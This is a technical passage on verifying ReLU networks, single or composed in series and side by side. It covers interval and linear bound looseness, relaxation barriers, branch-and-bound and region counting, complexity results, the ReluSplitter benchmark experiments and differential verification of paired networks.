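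Some of the loss is easy to avoid by merging linear layers. Gowal and colleagues merge a network's last linear layer with the property before they compute interval bounds. The same algebra works at an interface if the first network ends in a linear layer without a ReLU. The second network's first layer then computes V(Wx + b) = (VW)x + Vb, so the verifier can use |VW| instead of |V||W|. For p and q above, VW is 1 − 1 = 0, and the error disappears even with intervals. But intervals still lose any dependence that arises before the first network's last linear layer.

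### Depth, width and training

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures how loose intervals become as networks grow. It begins with networks without ReLUs, whose exact output range is easy to compute. For two layers, the true half-width of the output is |W₂W₁|r, and interval propagation gives |W₂||W₁|r. If the running example had no ReLUs, its first network would compute (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, with a true half-width of 1 and a computed half-width of 2. The paper defines tightness as the true width divided by the computed width, which is 0.5 here.

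For two layers of random weights with d neurons between them, tightness is about √(π/2d), or 0.056 when d is 500. Every two further layers multiply the upper limit on tightness by the same factor, so tightness falls exponentially with depth. With four layers and at least 500 neurons between consecutive layers, the computed widths are on average more than 300 times too large. Connecting two such networks in series through a 500-number interface makes eight layers, and the computed widths are then about 100,000 times too large. In experiments with random ReLU networks, tightness also fell polynomially with network width and exponentially with depth.

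Training can greatly change how tight a network's bounds are. On a small image classifier (CIFAR-10, changes of up to 2/255 per pixel), adversarial training gave a tightness of 0.001 and an accuracy of 81.2%. Training on interval bounds raised tightness to 0.803 but lowered accuracy to 63.0%. A user could train a detector or a generator this way so that it passes less error to the next network. For a detector, the loss of accuracy is a serious drawback because the proof does not cover the stop signs it misses.

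Two networks can each have tight bounds but loose bounds when combined. Interval bounds on a two-layer linear network are exact only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign. When the layers belong to different networks, this condition depends on the weights of both networks. The p and q example does not meet this condition. Intervals are exact for each network's linear part, but the combined sum has a true width of 0 and a computed width of 2. Training each network separately on interval bounds does not prevent this.

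Autoencoders have a related problem. Mao, Müller and colleagues analyse a linear map that compresses data with d numbers into k numbers and then reconstructs it without error. The map still enlarges a box around a data point, because the box contains many points that don't look like data, and the map moves those. If d is very large and k is 100, the smallest box that contains the true output is about 8 times as wide as the input box, and the box from layer-by-layer intervals is about 64 times as wide as the input box.

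Interval bounds also have a limit that no training removes. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider a classifier whose output should be negative at −2, positive at 0 and negative at 2. The output should also keep the right sign on every interval around each point that stops short of halfway to its neighbour. A network with one hidden layer can meet this requirement, but interval arithmetic cannot prove it on all of these intervals for any ReLU network. The output must cross zero at both −1 and 1, and whenever a network gives the same output at two separate points, the computed bounds for some interval strictly between them include that output. The bounds for some interval between −1 and 1 therefore include zero, so they cannot prove that the output is positive there.

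The theorem by Mirman and colleagues applies directly to networks in series, because its proof builds networks from smaller pieces and one of the building steps places one network after another. The theorem rules out proofs for all the intervals right up to the halfway points, but earlier work they cite shows that networks suited to interval proofs can still approximate continuous functions. Their stronger result also covers smaller intervals, with a limit of eight alternating points when each interval reaches a quarter of the way to the next point. It applies only to networks with a single hidden layer, which excludes most series.

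### The relaxation barrier

CROWN is one of many methods that relax each ReLU separately, as a function of its single input z. Salman and colleagues proved that none of these methods, including those that solve the dual problem, can give tighter bounds than the linear program with triangle constraints. In the example, this program gives the same bounds as CROWN, y ≤ 2.5 and w ≤ 0.3, so no other method of this kind would tighten them.

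To measure the barrier's effect in practice, they used a cluster of 1,000 machines to solve the linear programs for every neuron, which took more than 22 years of processor time. One test used an adversarially trained digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and allowed pixel changes of up to 0.1. The full linear programs left 61.6% of the test images unproved, compared with 71.3% for a fast method of the CROWN type. A complete solver with a one-hour limit left 34.4% unproved and found real errors for 16.3%. The barrier therefore accounted for at least 27 percentage points of the 61.6%. It mattered much less for a network trained against provable bounds, where the linear programs left 17.2% unproved, against a true figure of 14.5%.

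The theorem covers any feed-forward network, so it also covers feed-forward networks in series, which together form one deeper network, but all the measurements are for single classifiers.

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) found a way past the barrier in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, while still handling one neuron at a time. Instead of relaxing h = ReLU(z) as a function of z, they relax it as a function of all the inputs that make up z, each with its own limits. For h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) this replaces the triangle's upper line with two inequalities:

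h ≤ x₁ and h ≤ 1 − x₂.

The second of these gives y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 1 + x₁ ≤ 2. This bound is exact and makes the last ReLU stable, so the verifier proves w = 0 without branching. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, but finding the most useful one takes time proportional to the number of inputs. In their tests, a fast version of the method verified more than the best possible triangle-based method.

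Here the new relaxation can reduce the error only inside the first network, before the error reaches the interface. The last ReLU has a single input, y, so its new relaxation is the same triangle as before. The inequalities would help in a larger second network, but they depend on the bounds on the interface values, so loose bounds there would weaken them.

### Relaxing several neurons together

A verifier can go further and relax a whole layer of ReLUs jointly. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that this is not enough either, using two networks in series, f₁ and f₂. The convex hull of f₁'s outputs is the smallest convex set that contains them, so it includes every point on a straight line between two outputs. A relaxation that handles one layer at a time, however precisely, can't give a tighter bound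 than the extreme value of f₂ over this hull.

In the example, f₁ has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two outputs, u₁ and u₂. The outputs it can reach form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments that extend it along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The next network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, the L1 distance from (u₁, u₂) to (1, 1). The true minimum over the reachable outputs is 1. But (1, 1) is halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so it lies in the convex hull of those outputs, and the computed lower bound can't be above 0. Scaling up the second network's output weights increases this error without limit.

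Relaxing several layers jointly avoids the problem only if the relaxation spans the entire network. The proof inserts layers between f₁ and f₂ that copy their input unchanged, until no group of jointly relaxed layers includes layers from both networks. The error at the interface then remains even if each network is analyzed exactly on its own.

This obstacle arises only when the interface has at least two values. If a network has one output, the values it takes over a box form an unbroken interval, which is convex. That is why an exact answer was possible for ReLU(y − 2.2). An image interface has thousands of values, and the set of generated images is probably far from convex, so the gap between that set and its convex hull could be large. The theorem shows that bad cases exist, but not how common they are among trained generators.

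Joint relaxation still helps in some cases. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) and the later paper by Mao, Zhang and Vechev both compare what different relaxations can bound exactly. Triangle relaxations cannot exactly bound the maximum of two inputs between 0 and 1, whatever ReLU network computes it. For the network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1. A relaxation that also takes x₂ into account gives the same two inequalities that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use, and the bound is exact. It remains exact when this maximum feeds into another one with a new input x₃, because the first result doesn't depend on x₃. So error does not have to build up along a series of networks, at least when the inputs to each stage are independent of each other.

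### Geometric and functional loss

In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "geometric loss" for the gap between a layer's true values and the simpler set that replaces them. They distinguish it from functional loss, which occurs when the linear bound is looser than it needs to be over the simpler set. α-CROWN uses a box for the inputs of each ReLU layer and has no functional loss on that box, so its looseness in each layer is geometric.

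In the two-ReLU network, the pairs (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) fill a diamond with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1). The box around the diamond also contains the point (2, 1), which no input reaches. The two ReLUs add up to 3 at that point, and so does the linear bound, so a bound that must hold on the whole box can't be any lower there. The better bound, 1 + x₁, equals 2.5 at the same point, so it fails on the box, but it is still valid for the network because it holds on the diamond, which contains every pair the inputs can produce.

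Chiu and colleagues use the affine image, the set obtained by applying Wx + b to the previous layer's set, alongside the box and an ellipsoid from their earlier method, SDP-CROWN. The affine image is exact for the first layer. In later layers it keeps the dependence that the weights create between neurons, but it inherits any looseness in the previous layer's set. Using the affine image in full would require a matrix constraint that takes a great deal of computation, so they substitute a stricter condition that a graphics processor can check quickly.

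The tests used input regions that limit the Euclidean size of the change to an image. Boxes approximate these regions especially badly, because a box around a ball in n dimensions reaches √n times as far from the centre as the ball does. On the five classifiers with no special training to limit their sensitivity to input changes, the method verified between 17 and 57.5 percentage points more images than the best earlier method, without any branching. The largest gain was on an adversarially trained digit classifier, from 33% to 90.5%, where attacks showed that at most 98.5% of images could be verified. α-CROWN verified at most 5% on any of the five. With branching added, the gains were 27 to 63.5 points. On classifiers trained for low sensitivity, the method beat SDP-CROWN by only 2 to 11.5 points. On the three less regular CIFAR-10 classifiers, it took about three times as long per image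 as SDP-CROWN.

None of these queries contained a second network. On the five less regular classifiers, Chiu and colleagues added the affine image only at the first layer, where it is exact. At the interface between two networks, it would start from the first network's already loosened output set, so the gain could well be smaller. Generators are still a natural place to try it, because a region of latent vectors is often a ball and the pixels of a generated image depend strongly on each other.

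## How the number of branches grows

Neither standard bounding method could prove that w = ReLU(y − 2.2) is always 0 in the series example, but a verifier that branches can prove it with one split. Splitting ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where the error started, gives y = 2x₁ when that ReLU is on and y = x₁ + x₂ when it is off. Both are at most 2, so the input to the last ReLU is at most −0.2, which makes that ReLU stable and w equal to 0. Linear bounds had left two ReLUs unstable, which allows four combinations of on and off, but the verifier only had to check two cases.

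The order of the splits matters even here. If the verifier splits the last ReLU first, the "off" case is finished immediately because w is 0. In the "on" case, y must be at least 2.2, and the bound y ≤ 2.5 doesn't rule that out. The verifier then has to split ReLU(x₁ − x₂) too and ends up with three cases instead of two, unless it can use the condition y ≥ 2.2 to narrow the inputs. This suggests, as a rule of thumb, splitting near the start of a series, where the error begins, although some early ReLUs have almost no effect on the property.

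### Choose, split, tighten, prune

On larger queries, branch and bound repeats this cycle until it has decided every case. It can discard a case if the bounds prove the property there or if no input meets the case's conditions. If a case has no unstable ReLUs left, the network is linear there, and a linear program either finds a counterexample or shows that there is none. The search therefore eventually ends.

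The cases form a binary tree, which *Learning to Split* (2025) calls a splitting tree. The original query is at the root, each split adds two children, and the leaves are the cases that the verifier has decided. A tree with s splits has s + 1 leaves.

A split tightens the bounds in two ways. Replacing the relaxation with an exact line removes that ReLU's error, which was enough in the example. The condition on the ReLU's input, z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, also excludes some of the query's inputs, and a verifier that ignores it may keep working on a case that contains no inputs. Alpha-beta-CROWN uses this condition by adding a multiple of it to the linear bound. The multiplier is the β in the verifier's name, and the verifier adjusts it by gradient steps, much as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes.

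A verifier can also put off splitting for as long as possible. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and repairs the mismatch as it goes. It splits a ReLU only when repair isn't enough, and in many cases it never has to. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) uses the related fact that many neurons that are unstable over the whole input region become stable partway through the search, so the verifier can treat them as linear from then on.

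### The worst case

If pruning never works, a query with U unstable ReLUs has 2ᵁ leaves. Suppose a checked network has 30 unstable ReLUs and a specification network adds another 30:

- 2³⁰ is about 10⁹, or 18 minutes of work at a million cases per second.
- 2⁶⁰ is about 10¹⁸, or about 36,500 years at the same speed.

A solver can explore far fewer branches than these worst-case figures. Otherwise, nearly every stacked query would be infeasible, as would most single-network queries. The small certified digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues tested had 121 unstable ReLUs per query on average, which gives a worst case of about 10³⁶ leaves, but the solver explored about two cases per image.

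This is partly because good bounds decide most cases near the root, and partly because many combinations of on and off neurons don't occur for any input.

### Side by side: counting regions

If two networks read the same two inputs and have one hidden layer each, every ReLU switches between on and off along the line z = 0 in the plane of inputs. These lines divide the plane into regions, each with its own combination of on and off ReLUs, so the number of regions is the number of combinations that can occur.

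The first line makes two regions. The n-th line crosses at most n − 1 earlier lines, so it adds at most n regions. The total for n ReLUs is at most

1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1 + n(n + 1)/2.

This gives 466 regions for 30 ReLUs and 1,831 for 60. Adding the second network multiplies the possible cases by about four, compared with a billion under the worst-case formula.

With d inputs, each line becomes a flat surface of dimension d − 1, and the limit becomes the number of ways to choose at most d of the n ReLUs. When n is much larger than d, doubling n multiplies the limit by roughly 2ᵈ.

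| Inputs | Regions, 30 ReLUs | Regions, 60 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 466 | 1,831 |
| 5 | 174,437 | 5,985,198 |
| 60 or more | about 10⁹ | about 10¹⁸ |

So the geometry greatly limits the number of branches for a controller with a few inputs, but not for an image classifier with more pixels than ReLUs. The digit queries of Xie and colleagues had 784 pixels and at most 120 hidden ReLUs. The region count allows every combination of active and inactive ReLUs in these queries, so only pruning can reduce the number of branches.

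The number of cases a verifier visits also differs from the region count. One good bound can settle thousands of regions at once, but a verifier with loose bounds can spend time on combinations that never occur, because it hasn't yet ruled them out.

### In series: pieces can multiply

When two networks run in series, the first is linear inside each of its regions. The second network's ReLUs therefore switch along straight lines within each region, but the lines differ from region to region. If both networks have 30 ReLUs in one hidden layer and the first reads two inputs, each of the first network's 466 regions can break into as many as 466 smaller ones. That gives up to 217,156 regions, compared with up to 1,831 for the same 60 ReLUs side by side.

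A narrow interface lowers this limit. If only one number passes between the networks, the second network's lines are parallel within each region. They cut each region into at most 31 strips, so there are at most 14,446 regions in total.

The tent map shows how fast the pieces can multiply. It rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and two ReLUs compute it:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

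Feeding T into itself gives two tents, because the first T covers the whole interval twice. Each further copy doubles the number of tents, so k copies in series give 2ᵏ linear pieces from 2k ReLUs. Ten copies make 1,024 pieces from 20 ReLUs, while a single hidden layer of 20 ReLUs with one input can make at most 21 pieces.

Half of the ReLUs in this chain are stable, because the input to every ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Only the k ReLUs of the form ReLU(x − ½) can switch, and all 2ᵏ combinations of their states occur. The chain therefore reaches the worst case even though it has only one input.

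It also shows why a large number of pieces need not mean a long search. With a slope of ½ on the lower line of ReLU(x − ½), linear bounds give T(x) ≤ 2x − 2(x − ½) = 1, and the upper line gives T(x) ≥ 0. The same argument applies to each copy in turn, so a verifier can prove that the output stays between 0 and 1 for any k without splitting. Interval bounds are looser. They allow T(x) to range from −2 to 2 after the first copy, so a verifier that uses them would also treat the next ReLU(x) as unstable.

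Trained networks are unlikely to fold their inputs this neatly, but the tent map shows that no general limit on the number of pieces for networks in series can be close to the limit for networks placed side by side.

### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can split the input box into smaller boxes instead of splitting on ReLUs. Each split tightens the bounds on every neuron in both networks at once, and when the networks are connected in series, it also shrinks the box at the interface between them.

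In the running example, suppose the verifier cuts the range of x₂ at 0.5. Linear bounds give y ≤ 2.17 on the lower half, which is enough to show that the last ReLU is off. On the upper half they give y ≤ 2.33, which is too high. A second cut at 0.75 gives bounds of 2.15 and 2.2, and 2.2 is just low enough. Input splitting needs three boxes, while splitting the right ReLU took two cases.

If the threshold is 2 instead of 2.2, the difference is much larger. Any box that includes the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1 and has some width in both directions contains inputs on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂, so ReLU(x₁ − x₂) stays unstable there. On a square box of side s at that corner, the linear bound is y ≤ 2 + s/2, which gets closer to 2 with every cut but never reaches it. Splitting the ReLU immediately gives a bound of exactly 2. Input splitting is therefore poorly suited to properties that hold with no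 margin, at least with bounds of this kind.

The computation needed for input splitting depends mostly on the number of inputs. Cutting each of d ranges into k equal parts makes kᵈ boxes. For the four inputs of the aircraft-taxiing query, eight parts each make 4,096 boxes, which is manageable on a graphics processor. For a 784-pixel image, halving every range once makes about 10²³⁶ boxes. Verifiers cut only the inputs that seem to matter and stop splitting wherever the bounds suffice, but the number of boxes still grows exponentially if many pixels matter at once.

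In a stacked query, a detector that reads the same inputs as the checked network adds ReLUs but no inputs, so the exponent d stays the same. Each box takes longer to bound, though, and the boxes may have to be smaller because there is more to prove. Two copies of a network with independent inputs double d. A generator with only a few latent variables reduces d, but the flow models that Abu Zaid and colleagues used have as many latent variables as pixels (100 in their experiment), so they make input splitting no easier.

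PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on smaller networks and ReLUs on larger ones, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits inputs and ReLUs at the same time.

The 2026 results allow a rough comparison. Ladner and colleagues report that Agate, an unfinished verifier that combined interval bounds with input splitting, proved 85 properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs. SuperSimple, which used tighter bounds without branching, proved 54. On sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, the scores were almost equal, at 162 and 161. The two tools also differ in other ways, but the dependence on d would predict this pattern.

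ReLU splitting tends to work better than input splitting when there are many inputs and few unstable ReLUs, or when the property holds by a very small margin. Input splitting tends to work better when there are few inputs and many unstable ReLUs. It also works unchanged for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which have no on and off states to split.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) splits on the relation between a neuron in one network and the matching neuron in the other, instead of on each neuron's own state. On traffic-sign networks this solved 33 instances and used fewer cases than two versions that split neurons individually, which solved 23 and 24. On one set of digit networks it solved 54, about twice as many as individual splitting. But splitting on relations makes the method incomplete, so it can fail to decide a query even with unlimited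 time. It also needs pairs of corresponding neurons, which a stop-sign detector and a driving network don't have.

### What complexity theory rules out

The exponential worst case reflects the difficulty of the problem itself as well as the limits of current algorithms. Katz and colleagues showed that finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but an algorithm that always found one quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Proving that a property holds is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete.

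A benchmark in the 2026 competition uses the standard method for reaching this result, which is to encode a logic problem as a network. The problem, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". One way to build the network starts by representing true as 1 and false as 0.

- For the clause "a or b or not c", include ReLU(c − a − b). On inputs of 0 and 1 it outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
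- Let the first output be 1 minus the sum of these ReLUs. It reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
- For each variable x between 0 and 1, compute ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½), which is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Let the second output be the sum over all variables.

A counterexample is an input for which the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0, so the counterexamples are exactly the puzzle's solutions. For a puzzle with v variables and c clauses, the network has one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs. The benchmark goes up to 100 variables, or about 10³⁰ assignments, and four verifiers solved all 100 of its instances within time limits that averaged about 100 seconds. These random queries were evidently not hard, although NP-completeness implies that some queries of a given size are.

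Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that the problem remains NP-hard with a single layer, very simple properties and only minimal requirements on the weights. Their expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also fills a gap in an earlier proof, which claimed that a counterexample is quick to check without showing that some counterexample has numbers short enough to write down.

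*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, whatever the input region, provided the region has some width in every direction. It also describes a method for deciding whether such a network, without constant terms, ever gives a positive output. The method's running time grows with the smaller of roughly nᵈ⁻¹ and 2ⁿ, for n ReLUs and d inputs, so this problem is manageable when the network has few inputs or few ReLUs.

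They left open whether the number of inputs, d, could be removed from the exponent of n. It can be for a related problem, which is to decide whether a ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. Their method for that problem takes about (d + 1)ᵈ steps times a polynomial in the size of the layer. With d fixed at 5, the method scales to layers of almost any width, whereas n⁵ becomes impractical at a few thousand neurons.

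*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no verification algorithm can do essentially better on all networks than a simple method that lists every linear region, under the standard assumption that 3-SAT requires exponential time. The method starts with the regions of the first hidden layer, cuts each of them along the lines of the second layer, and continues to the last. With h hidden layers of at most n neurons, it takes about nʰᵈ steps, multiplied by a polynomial.

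Placing networks side by side mainly increases n in the formula, while placing them in series increases h, which is in the exponent. The same paper shows that verification remains NP-hard with one input if the number of layers can grow, which fits the behaviour of the tent map. A query with a deep classifier can therefore be hard even if the generator before it has very few latent variables.

All of these statements describe the worst network of a given size, so a user can't predict from them how much time a particular detector will add to a particular query.

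### Adding unstable ReLUs without changing the function

*Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) introduces ReluSplitter, a tool that replaces a stable ReLU with a small group of neurons that computes the same output but contains two unstable ReLUs. This comes close to adding unstable ReLUs to a network without changing anything else, which would isolate their effect on solving time.

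Let z be the original ReLU's input, with limits l and u, and choose a number τ between them. In the simplest version the replacement is:

```
a = ReLU(z − τ)
b = ReLU(τ − z)
output = ReLU(a − b + τ)
```

If z is above τ, then a = z − τ and b = 0. If z is below τ, then a = 0 and b = τ − z. Either way, a − b + τ equals z, so the output is ReLU(z), as before. But z − τ and τ − z can each be positive or negative, so both new ReLUs are unstable. The full version also multiplies a and b by random factors and later divides them out.

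In Li and Nguyen's example, z = x₁ + x₂ + 1 lies between 3 and 7, and τ is 4.5. The input to a then ranges from −1.5 to 2.5, and the input to b from −2.5 to 1.5. The original network had two unstable ReLUs and the new one has four, so the worst case rises from 4 branches to 16. The number of combinations that can occur rises by less, because exactly one of a and b is on except when z = τ. Splitting one of them therefore settles the other.

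The new pair also loosens the bounds before any branching. In this example, a − b is exactly z − τ, but the standard relaxation gives an upper bound on a − b that is too high by as much as 0.94. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the extra branches and the looser bounds that instability causes.

The replacement also adds neurons and one more layer, so Li and Nguyen built a control. They replaced the same neurons with groups of the same size and structure, but chose the numbers so that the new neurons stayed stable. Any difference between the two versions should come mostly from instability. The match isn't perfect, because the random factors in the unstable version can loosen some kinds of bounds by themselves.

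They started from competition queries that the verifiers could solve within one or two minutes and allowed three times as long for the modified ones. In fully connected networks, they replaced the ReLUs in the first layer that were always on. In convolutional networks, where many outputs share one set of weights, they replaced every filter in the first layer and picked the τ that made the most outputs unstable. The table gives the extra time as a multiple of the original time, so 1 means verification took twice as long.

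| Networks | Verifier | Same size, stable: mean (median) | Unstable: mean (median) | Unstable: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 5 inputs | alpha-beta-CROWN | −0.07 (−0.08) | −0.02 (0.00) | 0.46 |
| Aircraft, 5 inputs | NeuralSAT | 0.13 (0.07) | 0.85 (0.19) | 5.72 |
| Digits, fully connected | alpha-beta-CROWN | 0.07 (0.07) | 11.61 (0.10) | 148.78 |
| Digits, fully connected | NeuralSAT | 0.11 (0.07) | 5.39 (0.29) | 65.16 |
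| Images, convolutional | alpha-beta-CROWN | 0.12 (0.13) | 1.99 (0.87) | 25.16 |
| Images, convolutional | NeuralSAT | 0.11 (0.12) | 8.83 (1.63) | 44.52 |
| Images, residual | alpha-beta-CROWN | 3.05 (0.01) | 6.23 (0.06) | 185.23 |
| Images, residual | NeuralSAT | 0.07 (0.03) | 3.94 (0.88) | 78.40 |

In most rows, the extra neurons and the extra layer added about 10% to the average time when they were stable and made it several times longer when they were unstable. The exception is alpha-beta-CROWN on the residual networks, where it timed out on some of the control queries. Li and Nguyen don't explain the timeouts, and about half of its average slowdown there can't be due to instability.

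The medians are far below the means because many of the queries were trivial. On those, the verifier spends most of its time loading files, so a few more branches add little to the total. The harder queries slowed down much more, but the time limit cut some runs short, so the full slowdown is unknown. Li and Nguyen reran 55 modified queries that had timed out on the convolutional and residual networks, allowing 20 minutes for each, and only 7 finished.

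Alpha-beta-CROWN barely slowed down on the aircraft networks. They have only five inputs, and alpha-beta-CROWN can split inputs as well as ReLUs, so it probably avoided the new branches by splitting the input box. Marabou, the solver that Xie and colleagues extended for their stacked queries, had its solving time on the same networks increase by 184% on average, and it timed out on 13 of 41 modified queries on the digit networks.

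The control is perhaps the more encouraging half of the experiment for someone adding a specification network, because it suggests that a detector whose ReLUs are nearly all stable on the input region would add little to the solving time. But Li and Nguyen changed only the first layer, and none of their queries contained a second network.

The 2026 competition included 120 ReluSplitter queries, some on modified networks and some on the originals. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all of them, with 96 proofs and 24 counterexamples. So did Vibecheck, a verifier that a team at Stony Brook University wrote with an AI coding assistant. SuperSimple found the same 24 counterexamples but only 28 of the 96 proofs. The other 68 proofs needed steps beyond two rounds of bound propagation, usually branching, though SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and may have run out of time on a few.

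## Why separate bounds fail for networks that share an input

A verifier can compute the exact range of every output in a side-by-side query and still fail to prove the property. The property concerns the outputs that two networks give for the same input, and the range of each network's outputs over all inputs doesn't show which outputs occur together.

Suppose a camera image is a single brightness value x between 0 and 1. The detector outputs "yes" when x − 0.6 is positive, and the driving network fails to brake when 0.4 − x is positive. Each expression ranges from −0.6 to 0.4. From these ranges alone, a verifier can't rule out that the detector outputs "yes" while the driving network fails to brake, even though this would require x to be both above 0.6 and below 0.4. If the verifier keeps both expressions as functions of x, it can add them and get −0.2 for every x, so they can't both be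 positive.

Neither network in this example has a ReLU, so there is no looseness to remove and no neuron to split. A verifier with only the two ranges would need to split the input.

### Two copies of the small network

The problem is easiest to measure when the two networks are the same. Take two copies of the two-ReLU network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and give both the same inputs between 0 and 1. Call their outputs y′ and y″. The difference y′ − y″ is always 0, but most methods give much wider bounds on it:

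| Method | Bounds on y′ − y″ |
|---|---|
| Intervals for each copy, then subtract | [−3, 3] |
| Range of each copy from linear bounds, then subtract | [−2.5, 2.5] |
| Exact range of each copy, then subtract | [−2, 2] |
| Linear bounds in the shared input | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| Tracking the difference layer by layer | [0, 0] |

Subtracting the ranges allows y′ and y″ to come from different inputs. Even the exact ranges give [−2, 2] when subtracted, because y is 2 at x₁ = x₂ = 1 and 0 at x₁ = x₂ = 0. So more branching inside each copy can't improve on [−2, 2] if the verifier subtracts the ranges at the end.

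Linear bounds do much better if the verifier subtracts them before it computes their extreme values. The upper bound on one copy is the one from the series example, and the lower bound on the other uses a line of slope ½ for the unstable ReLU:

```
y′ ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5
y″ ≥ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂
```

The terms in x₁ and x₂ cancel, which leaves y′ − y″ ≤ 0.5, and exchanging the copies gives the lower bound of −0.5. A verifier can find both bounds by merging the two copies into one network and running α-CROWN.

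The remaining 0.5 comes from relaxing the same ReLU twice. When x₁ = x₂, the input to ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is 0, and the relaxation allows each copy to independently output any value from 0 to 0.5. The triangle relaxation is just as wide at this point, so the full linear program gives 0.5 too.

Branching has a similar problem. If two copies of a network each have U unstable ReLUs, there are 2²ᵁ combinations of on and off states, but at most 2ᵁ of them can occur, because matching ReLUs are always in the same state. A solver that isn't given this constraint has to rule out the other combinations through its bounds.

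### Tracking the difference layer by layer

Differential verification computes bounds on the difference between two networks at every layer, alongside the usual bounds on each network. Let h′ and h″ be the values entering a layer in the two networks, and let Δh = h′ − h″. If both networks receive the same input, Δh is 0 at the first layer.

The layer computes z′ = W′h′ + b′ in one network and z″ = W″h″ + b″ in the other. Subtracting these and rearranging gives

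```
Δz = W′Δh + (W′ − W″)h″ + (b′ − b″)
```

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers. The other two add the effect of any change in this layer's weights and constants. The formula is exact. If the layer is identical in both networks, only the first term remains.

The ReLUs need more care, because each one can be on, off or unstable, which gives nine cases for a pair:

| States of the two ReLUs | Difference between their outputs |
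|---|---|
| Both off | 0 |
| Both on | Δz |
| First on, second off | z′ |
| First off, second on | −z″ |
| One off, one unstable (two cases) | the unstable ReLU's relaxed output, with the right sign |
| First on, second unstable | Δz − ReLU(−z″), with the ReLU relaxed |
| First unstable, second on | Δz + ReLU(−z′), with the ReLU relaxed |
| Both unstable | between the two lines below |

When both are unstable, the output difference always lies between 0 and Δz, because a ReLU can shrink the difference between two numbers but can't enlarge or reverse it. If Δz has limits −p and q, with p and q positive, two lines contain every possible value:

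```
−p(q − Δz)/(p + q)  ≤  ReLU(z′) − ReLU(z″)  ≤  q(Δz + p)/(p + q)
```

The upper line has the same form as in the standard relaxation, but it uses limits on the difference Δz instead of limits on z. At Δz = 0, the line is too high by pq/(p + q). This error depends on how much the two networks differ, however wide the input region is.

With two identical copies, Δz is 0 in every layer, so the verifier gets [0, 0] without splitting anything.

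The method also handles small changes to the weights. Suppose the second network uses ReLU(x₁ − 0.9x₂) instead of ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Then Δz = −0.1x₂, which lies between −0.1 and 0, and so does the difference between the outputs. These bounds are exact, since the difference reaches −0.1 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. Linear bounds in the shared input, with the best slopes, give about [−0.53, 0.5]. Tracking the difference therefore proves in one pass that the outputs never differ by more than 0.2, while the linear bounds would need branching.

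### Why the networks have to match

The two networks need the same number of layers, and the verifier has to pair each neuron in one with a neuron in the other. If one layer is narrower, the verifier can add rows of zeros to make the widths equal. The rules are sound for any pairing, but they give tight bounds only if paired neurons compute nearly the same thing.

The benefit of comparing neurons in pairs depends on which neurons are paired. If the two hidden neurons in the second copy are swapped, the networks still agree on every input, but the verifier now compares x₁ + x₂ with x₁ − x₂. Their difference is 2x₂, which can be as large as 2. One ReLU in each pair is on and the other is unstable, so each pair needs its own relaxation. The errors add up to [−0.5, 0.5], the same as for linear bounds in the shared input, so the benefit is lost.

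### From ReluDiff to VeryDiff

Paulsen and colleagues introduced differential verification in 2020 with ReluDiff and improved its approximations in NeuroDiff later that year. Both tools bound the numerical difference between two networks with intervals whose endpoints are functions of the input. A company that prunes a tested network before deployment can use these tools to check whether the smaller version behaves the same way. In such a query, the original is the specification network and the pruned version is the checked network.

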